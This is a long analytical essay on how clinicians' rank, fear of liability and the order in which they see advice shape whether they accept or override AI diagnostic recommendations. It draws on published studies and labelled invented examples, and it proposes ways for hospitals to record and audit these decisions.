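Participants penalised the radiologist who recommended less than the AI. They also gave this radiologist the lowest overall rating, 6.82 out of 10 compared with about 7.5 in the other groups. They did not penalise the radiologist who recommended more than the AI.

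That second finding lacks a baseline, because no group saw a radiologist recommend an immediate scan without AI. If such a radiologist would have scored 5.0 for agreement, the 4.63 would be a penalty too. Patients still seem to have given the radiologist's opinion more weight than the AI's, since more of them wanted an immediate scan when only the radiologist recommended it than when only the AI did.

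Reactions also depended on how much medical care people generally want. About 40 per cent of the participants were "maximisers", who prefer to do everything possible. Compared with people who had no strong preference, maximisers agreed more with the radiologist who recommended more care than the AI (by 0.82 points) and less with the one who recommended less (by 0.47). "Minimisers", who prefer to wait or do only what is necessary, agreed less with the radiologist who recommended more (by 0.43), but did not agree significantly more with the one who recommended less. A radiologist who overrides a flag therefore can't count on support even from patients who prefer less care.

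With surgery, the cautious choice can be not to operate. In *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, most of the 525 respondents sided with whichever adviser opposed an operation, 77 per cent when that was the AI and 91 per cent when it was the clinician. Surgery to correct eyesight, as in these cases, is usually optional, while untreated lung cancer can kill, so people in both this study and the lung cancer study may have backed whichever adviser seemed to be avoiding the worse outcome.

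The survey of medical students and ophthalmologists in Jordan recorded stated attitudes, not behaviour. Asked whether physicians or developers should answer for the results of using AI, 66 per cent of the ophthalmologists chose physicians. The share was 64 per cent among residents and 71 per cent among specialists with more than ten years' experience, but the difference was not significant.

The machine's apparent confidence may also affect who is held responsible. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), clinicians divided liability among several parties after an AI had written a prescription and an overseeing clinician had agreed to it. They assigned slightly less to the overseeing clinician when the AI had been highly confident. If hospitals and courts take the same view, clinicians who agree with a wrong recommendation will be blamed less when the machine was highly confident.

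### How colleagues rate a doctor who uses AI

Fear of a lawsuit pushes doctors to follow the machine's advice, but concern for their reputation may make them reluctant to be seen using it. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a physician who recommended a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The researchers randomly varied whether the physician used generative AI, the kind of software behind chatbots.

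| How the physician used AI | Competence (1–7) | Clinical skill (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.99 | 5.93 |
| To check a decision | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| As the main tool for deciding | 3.71 | 3.79 |

Clinicians rated a physician's competence a full point lower even when the physician only used AI to check a decision, although the same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7). The public also rated physicians who used AI as less competent. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at 3.66 if the physician used AI for diagnosis and 3.85 if there was no mention of AI.

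The Johns Hopkins invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 people, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, which could skew the figures. The experiment varied how the physician used AI, not whether the physician followed or overrode it, so it can't show that colleagues admire an override.

Together, the two pressures could lead doctors to follow the machine without mentioning it, to avoid both being blamed for ignoring a correct flag and looking dependent on software. No experiment has tested this, but if doctors do this, researchers who rely on what they hear on ward rounds would underestimate the machine's influence.

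### One flag, two doctors

An override has different consequences for a junior than for the senior who is responsible for the patient. Suppose software flags a spot on a lung scan. After taking the flag into account, a resident and an attending each put the chance of cancer at 1.4 per cent and think the spot is benign.

The attending signs the report and carries most of the responsibility. The jurors' percentages in the lung cancer case can serve as a rough scale for the attending's blame, *B*, which is 65 for missing a cancer without AI and 79 for missing one that the AI had flagged. The cost of a follow-up scan, *F*, is set at 1. If recording a reading before seeing the AI's flag reduces blame in the same proportion as in the brain bleed experiment, *B* falls from 79 to 56.

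| Attending's situation | Expected blame for dismissing the spot | Cost of a follow-up scan | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 0.014 × 65 = 0.91 | 1 | Dismiss |
| Flag on file | 0.014 × 79 = 1.11 | 1 | Scan |
| Flag on file, but the attending had already recorded "benign" | 0.014 × 56 = 0.78 | 1 | Dismiss |

The attending's opinion of the spot is the same in all three rows. The jurors' extra blame changes the decision only because 1.4 per cent lies between the two thresholds, 1/79 (1.27 per cent) and 1/65 (1.54 per cent). Outside that narrow band, it would make no difference. If fear of a lawsuit changes many decisions, doctors must either see many borderline cases or expect a much larger penalty than the jurors imposed.

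The resident has different choices, including passing the problem to someone more senior. All the resident's figures below are invented. "Cost now" is the resident's immediate loss of standing with the attending, and the totals add the expected blame.

| Resident's choice | Blame if it is cancer | Cost now, approachable attending | Total | Cost now, forbidding attending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
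| Dismiss the flag silently | 40 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Report the flag and say the spot looks benign | 10 | 0.1 | **0.24** | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Recommend a scan | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

A resident with an approachable attending is better off reporting the flag. The attending then has to answer for it, and orders the scan. A study would count this as accepting the machine's advice, although neither doctor believed it. If the attending is forbidding, the resident is better off saying nothing. If the attending then doesn't open the software's output, he or she has in effect dismissed the flag without seeing it, and the patient goes home without a scan.

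Court records support the assumption that residents and attendings share the blame, though they can't be used to quantify how it is shared. *Medical Liability of Residents in Taiwan Criminal Court* examined 40 criminal malpractice cases involving residents between 2000 and 2014. Attendings were co-defendants in 33 of them. Courts convicted residents in five cases and also convicted the attending in three of those.

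The rest of the argument about rank is inference. The jury experiments described the doctor only as "a radiologist" or "a physician", and Yang and colleagues didn't vary the seniority of the doctor their participants rated. Researchers could test the effect of rank by giving mock jurors the lung cancer case and randomly varying whether a resident or an attending first dismissed the flag, and whether the resident told the attending about it. They would need about 150 people in each of the four groups to detect a difference between 60 and 75 per cent siding with the patient, fewer in total than read the brain bleed case in the *NEJM AI* experiment.

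## Choosing who sees which advice, and when

A resident with an intimidating attending may find it safest to dismiss the machine's flag and tell nobody. Before turning on the software, a hospital can make this less likely by deciding who writes down an opinion, who sees the machine's advice and who hears about a disagreement.

### Writing down a view first

Many clinicians already make up their minds before they consult software. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes staff in Danish hospitals who reordered their work so that they could reach their own view first. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German trainee in general practice said of language models, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

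Clinicians should write down their judgement and how confident they are in it, because a judgement kept private leaves no record for an audit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study of 27 people, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer when the two disagreed. Without a record of confidence, auditors could mistake a confident group for one that distrusts machines.

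Clinicians should make the entry after they have seen the information the machine uses, but before they see its advice. In the online trauma study by Mastrianni and colleagues, participants often answered before hearing the examination findings, and they changed their first answer in 89 of 816 decisions. If a team leader records a judgement that early, a later change of plan may seem to be due to the machine when the examination findings caused it. In an emergency, there may only be time to say one word to a colleague who is taking notes.

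### The machine's advice before or after

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven saw diagnoses from a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

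Physicians scored 75 per cent on average without AI, 82 per cent when the AI came second and 85 per cent when it came first. The AI alone scored 87 per cent. The confidence interval for the difference between the two orders runs from about 2 points in favour of AI second to 8 points in favour of AI first, so the trial doesn't show which order is better overall.

The AI-first group did 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). According to an earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five people, then compared individual cases with a t-test. A physician's answers tend to resemble each other across cases, so the true p-value is probably larger.

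Answering first took about a minute longer per case, but it let the researchers see what the AI had changed. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The same count is impossible for the AI-first group because those physicians never recorded an unaided answer.

An average can also hide what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions either before or after seeing an AI's suggestion, which was right about 79 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the physicians who saw its suggestion first did worse, even though both groups had two chances to decide on each image. Columbia University reports that deference was particularly strong when the AI's written explanations came first.

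The two trials are compatible, because showing advice first can help on average and still lead physicians to accept more of the machine's mistakes. In an invented example, a physician is right in 80 of 100 cases and makes errors independently of the AI. When the two disagree, showing the advice first raises the physician's acceptance of right advice from 65 to 80 per cent, and of wrong advice from 25 to 45 per cent.

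| AI's accuracy | Extra mistakes corrected | Extra right answers lost | Net effect per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 × 0.15 = 2.7 | 8 × 0.20 = 1.6 | 1.1 more correct |
| 75% | 15 × 0.15 = 2.25 | 20 × 0.20 = 4.0 | 1.75 fewer correct |

With these rates, the two orders give equally good results when the AI is right 84 per cent of the time. A hospital would need to measure how its own software and staff perform to know which order would work better there.

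Studies of other tasks disagree on whether advice helps more early or late. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people counted brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Using AI as a check at the end reduced systematic under-counting by about 24 percentage points compared with using it from the start, but participants tended to prefer having it from the start. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards.

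Some comparisons can't separate the effect of when clinicians see the advice from the effect of their experience. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists diagnosed first, then corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their wrong answers when the AI disagreed. Residents used the AI alongside their own work. Any difference between the two groups could come from their training rather than from when they saw the advice.

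The pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure strengthened the influence of an AI's estimate. Showing the advice first may therefore be riskiest on a busy night, which is also when staff would most like to save a minute by doing so.

For most decisions, it seems worth taking a minute to record a judgement before seeing the machine's advice, because this protects against wrong advice and makes an audit possible. A hospital with very accurate software could reasonably show the advice first, or randomise the order by patient for a few months and compare the final decisions.

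### Keeping the machine's opinion independent

Everett's two groups differed in what the software saw as well as in the order of advice. When the physician went first, the software received the physician's answers along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its second opinion still partly repeated them. In a sample of 58 cases, the software's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received them, and 3 per cent of the time when it had not.

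Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight kinds of model. When the prompt included a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Stating in the prompt that the clinician was uncertain restored the lost accuracy in all three models they tried it with.

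The simplest protection is to store the first judgement where the software can't read it. This is hard if the software reads the whole patient record, because the resident's admission note probably contains the suspected diagnosis.

Giving the software the clinician's reasoning can also help. Expert reasoning raised the share of cases in which the models listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, though part of the gain came from models repeating a correct diagnosis already on the expert's list. A hospital could get both benefits by running the software twice, first on the patient's data alone and then with the clinician's reasoning added, and labelling each result.

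### The attending's view, and who speaks first

A resident can treat the attending's agreement with the machine as a second opinion only if the attending decided before seeing the machine's advice. Suppose the attending and the machine are each right in 90 per cent of decisions about whether to treat, and their errors are independent. They agree in 82 of 100 cases and are right in 81 of those, or 98.8 per cent. If the attending simply repeats the machine's recommendation, the recommendation they share is right only 90 per cent of the time, but the resident may still take it for two separate opinions.

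A resident who phones the attending should read the software's advice before the call, but describe the patient and ask for the attending's opinion before saying what the software advised. If the advice differs from that opinion, reporting it means contradicting a senior. The resident can prepare for this by saying at the start of the call that there is a recommendation to discuss afterwards.

On a ward round, the equivalent rule is that the most junior person speaks first. The attending then hears that person's opinion before influencing it, just as blinded second reading keeps the first reader of a mammogram from influencing the second. But a resident who speaks first risks being corrected in public, and one who has worked with the same attending for months may already know which answer the attending prefers. Having everyone write down their answers and reveal them together reduces the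 first problem but not the second.

Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict in intensive care units*, recommend rounds that invite dissent and a designated devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the plan. Assigning the role makes objecting part of someone's duties, which should reduce the social risk of doing it. They note that devil's advocacy has improved decisions in controlled studies, but mostly outside medicine, and that meta-analyses find only a weak link between disagreement about a task and team performance. Speaking in order of rank takes little effort, so a team can try it without strong proof, but a hospital should not count on it to catch dangerous errors.

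### Who gets the alert

An alert is most useful to someone who can examine the patient and act. A bedside nurse knows the patient but may need a doctor's order to act. A resident can write the order but can also dismiss the alert without telling anyone. An attending has the authority but is often elsewhere, and will soon stop reading alerts if most are false. Sending the alert to everyone makes it hard to ignore, but the team leader may then have to abandon an announced plan in front of the team.

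One untested suggestion is to send the alert to the bedside nurse and the resident at the same time. Either can call the attending, and the software notifies the attending if neither has responded within 15 minutes. The nurse then doesn't have to make the case for the alert to a doctor who hasn't seen it, and the resident can't dismiss it without seeing it. The alert should recommend an examination rather than a treatment, so that nobody can cite it as an order.

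The hospital also has to decide who sees that the software found nothing, and when. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) warns that such a result can make radiologists search less carefully, and may be the situation with the highest risk of missed cancers. In the German screening programme that Eisemann and colleagues studied, radiologists saw the label "normal" in the worklist before they opened the examination. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest. The software could instead withhold the label until the radiologist has recorded an initial assessment.

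### When a third person decides

A third opinion helps most when the third person is good at the cases on which the first two disagree. Suppose again that a resident is right 80 per cent of the time and a machine 90 per cent. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 26 of 100 patients. Always following the machine gives 90 correct decisions. If a third clinician settles the disagreements and is right in 90 per cent of them, the total rises to 95.4, or one extra correct decision for about every five consultations. But disagreements tend to involve difficult cases. If the third clinician is right in only 75 per cent of them, the total is 91.5, or one extra correct decision for about every 17 consultations.

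The workload can also grow quickly. In the mammography experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, the second reader agreed with a human first reader 92.8 per cent of the time and with the AI 80.3 per cent of the time. If every disagreement went to a third reader, that person would review 197 of every 1,000 readings with the AI, compared with 72 with a human first reader. The set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the numbers would be different in a real service.

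A hospital should therefore reserve compulsory third opinions for disagreements in which one option could do serious or irreversible harm, such as a drug dose above a set limit. The rule should apply automatically, so that a resident doesn't have to choose to go over the attending's head and the attending has less reason to take the third opinion as an insult. It also shouldn't depend on the attending noticing a disagreement. Jabaley and colleagues cite research in which physicians consistently rated collaboration better than nurses did.

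The attending should not supervise the third person, who ideally should see both opinions without their sources. Hiding the source is feasible. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists tried to tell whether a reading came from a junior radiologist or an AI. They were right in 407 cases, wrong in 378 and unsure in 734. However, Sossavi's second readers corrected more errors when they knew the source. The third person could record a decision first, then learn the sources and decide whether to change that decision.

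If the patient can't wait, the rule also needs a default. For many disagreements that would be whichever option staff can most easily reverse.

### Training juniors, or changing leaders

Rules about order will achieve little if juniors write down a concern and then drop it as soon as the attending disapproves. Friedman and colleagues found that anaesthesia residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than residents who had received only general teamwork training. Because both groups received training, the difference suggests that its content mattered, not just the attention residents received.

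A similar idea failed with more experienced doctors. In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), 71 fully qualified anaesthesiologists in Boston faced a simulated operation in which problems came from a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist. Thirty-five had a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before the simulation, and the other 36 had it afterwards. The groups did not differ significantly in any of the three events.

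With groups of that size, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 33 percentage points in the share who spoke up, so it is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one. Participants said the obstacles included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience, and the repercussions they expected. Learning a good opening sentence doesn't remove the last two, so a short workshop might do little.

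They also said that a second opinion made speaking up easier. Machine advice that supports a junior's concern might serve as one, but it would help only if the attending takes it seriously.

Larger team-training programmes have also had mixed results. Jabaley and colleagues describe an intensive care unit that reported fewer serious complications and lower mortality with team training, and a large programme associated with lower surgical mortality. A controlled trial at several sites found no effect on staff behaviour or patients. The programmes changed several things at once, so even the good results don't show that challenging seniors caused the improvement.

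The alternative is to change how senior clinicians behave. Pack, Columbus and colleagues (2022), in *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, interviewed obstetricians who had played the erring consultant in Taylor's simulations. Many had assumed that not being rude was enough to make them approachable. Staff named more active habits, such as being on the ward, thinking aloud about doubts and debriefing afterwards. One resident would not have felt comfortable calling an on-duty obstetrician who had left the hospital.

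These interviews show what staff believe would help, but they don't measure how much it would change behaviour. The best experimental evidence is still Barzallo Salazar's trial, in which students spoke up far more often after an explicit invitation than after a discouraging instruction. An attending who wants to hear objections to machine advice should therefore ask for them directly, such as by saying, "The software recommends treatment. I'd wait, but I'm not certain. What did you write down?"

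### What to log

An audit should follow each decision from the first judgement to the patient's outcome. This invented entry continues the case of the resident on night duty:

| Field | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Resident, 02:10: "do not treat", confidence 3 of 5 | Lock the entry before any advice appears |
| Machine advice | "Treat", displayed 02:11, opened 02:12, version 4.1 | Log it even if nobody opens it |
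| Colleague's view | Attending, 02:20: "do not treat", had not seen the machine's advice | Note what the colleague already knew |
| Final decision | Resident, 02:25: no antibiotics | Name the person who decided, who may not be the one who typed the order |
| Ranks | Second-year resident, attending | Record the year of training as well |
| Outcome | Bacteria in the blood sample two days later | Have reviewers judge the right answer without seeing who advised what |

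The log should include every eligible patient. A log of only the examinations that German radiologists opened in the AI software would have contained too many that the AI had already classified as normal. The log should also record the version number, because an update can change the software's accuracy. Diagnostic Imaging reports that an editorial recommended routine local audits. These are especially useful after updates.

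Reviewers can then sort the decisions into three categories from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). An *improvement* is a wrong first diagnosis that the pathologist corrected after right advice. A *missed opportunity* is a wrong diagnosis that stayed wrong despite right advice. An *accuracy loss* is a right diagnosis that became wrong after the AI's advice appeared. A hospital should split accuracy losses by whether the AI was wrong, because people also change right answers for their own reasons.

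The sorting matters because a raw override rate can make very different behaviour look the same. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, counted who was right when readers and an AI disagreed:

| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| AI right | 174 (55%) | 238 (63%) | 560 (67%) |
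| Reader right | 145 (45%) | 142 (37%) | 278 (33%) |

Suppose that consultants and junior residents both overrode the AI in 45 per cent of these disagreements. The consultants' overrides could all have been right, while at least 100 of the junior residents' 380 or so must have been wrong. A manager who saw only the identical rates would conclude that rank made no difference.

Clinicians will fill in the log honestly only if they trust the people who read it, especially since it could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. INSEAD Knowledge describes a radiology department that encouraged staff to note where they disagreed with the AI and discuss the patterns together. It also recommends that performance reviews reward sound judgement, including prudent overrides.

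### How many disagreements an audit needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether attendings accept machine advice in 65 per cent of disagreements and residents in 80 per cent. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The average of the two rates is 0.725, so the number of disagreements needed in each rank is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.725 × 0.275) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 0.20)]² / (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 138

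If 5 per cent of cases produce a disagreement, that means 138 / 0.05 = 2,760 cases per rank.

This assumes that the disagreements are independent, as if each came from a different clinician. When each clinician contributes *m* disagreements, the total must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are. With ten disagreements each and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the audit needs about 262 disagreements, or 5,240 cases, per rank.

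A small department can't solve this by waiting longer, because however many cases its clinicians read, they provide no more information than (number of clinicians) / ρ independent disagreements would. With five attendings and a ρ of 0.1, that limit is 50, far short of 138. The department would have to pool its data with other hospitals or look only for much larger differences.

Analysing right and wrong advice separately requires even more cases. If the machine is right in 70 per cent of disagreements, finding 138 disagreements in which it was right takes about 3,940 cases per rank, and finding 138 in which it was wrong takes 9,200. Allowing for repeated decisions by the same people would raise both figures. Most hospitals will learn more from closely reading each case in which the advice was wrong than from testing the difference between ranks.

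### When the attending has already settled it

The log can look complete and still contain no independent opinions. If the attending announces a plan at the start of the round and the residents type their "first" judgements afterwards, the entries will mostly match the attending's view. A count of disagreements would then suggest that the team's members rarely disagree.

Researchers can detect this by using the time stamps to compare entries that residents made before they knew the attending's view with entries they made afterwards, while the machine's advice was still hidden from them both times. The figures below are invented, and are again based on the assumptions that the resident is right 80 per cent of the time, that the attending and the machine are each right 90 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent.

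| Resident's "first" judgement | Matches the attending | Matches the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Entered before the attending's view | 74% | 74% |
| Entered after the attending's view | 94% | 80% |

Agreement with the attending has risen by 20 points and agreement with the machine by 6. If the later cases had been easier, both should have risen by similar amounts. The smaller rise also comes from copying, because a resident who adopts the attending's answer will more often match the machine, which is just as accurate as the attending.

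The record system can hide the attending's note until the resident's entry is locked, but the resident may already have heard a senior colleague's opinion in the corridor. Before it accepts a first judgement, the form should therefore also ask the resident, "Has anyone senior already told you what they think?"
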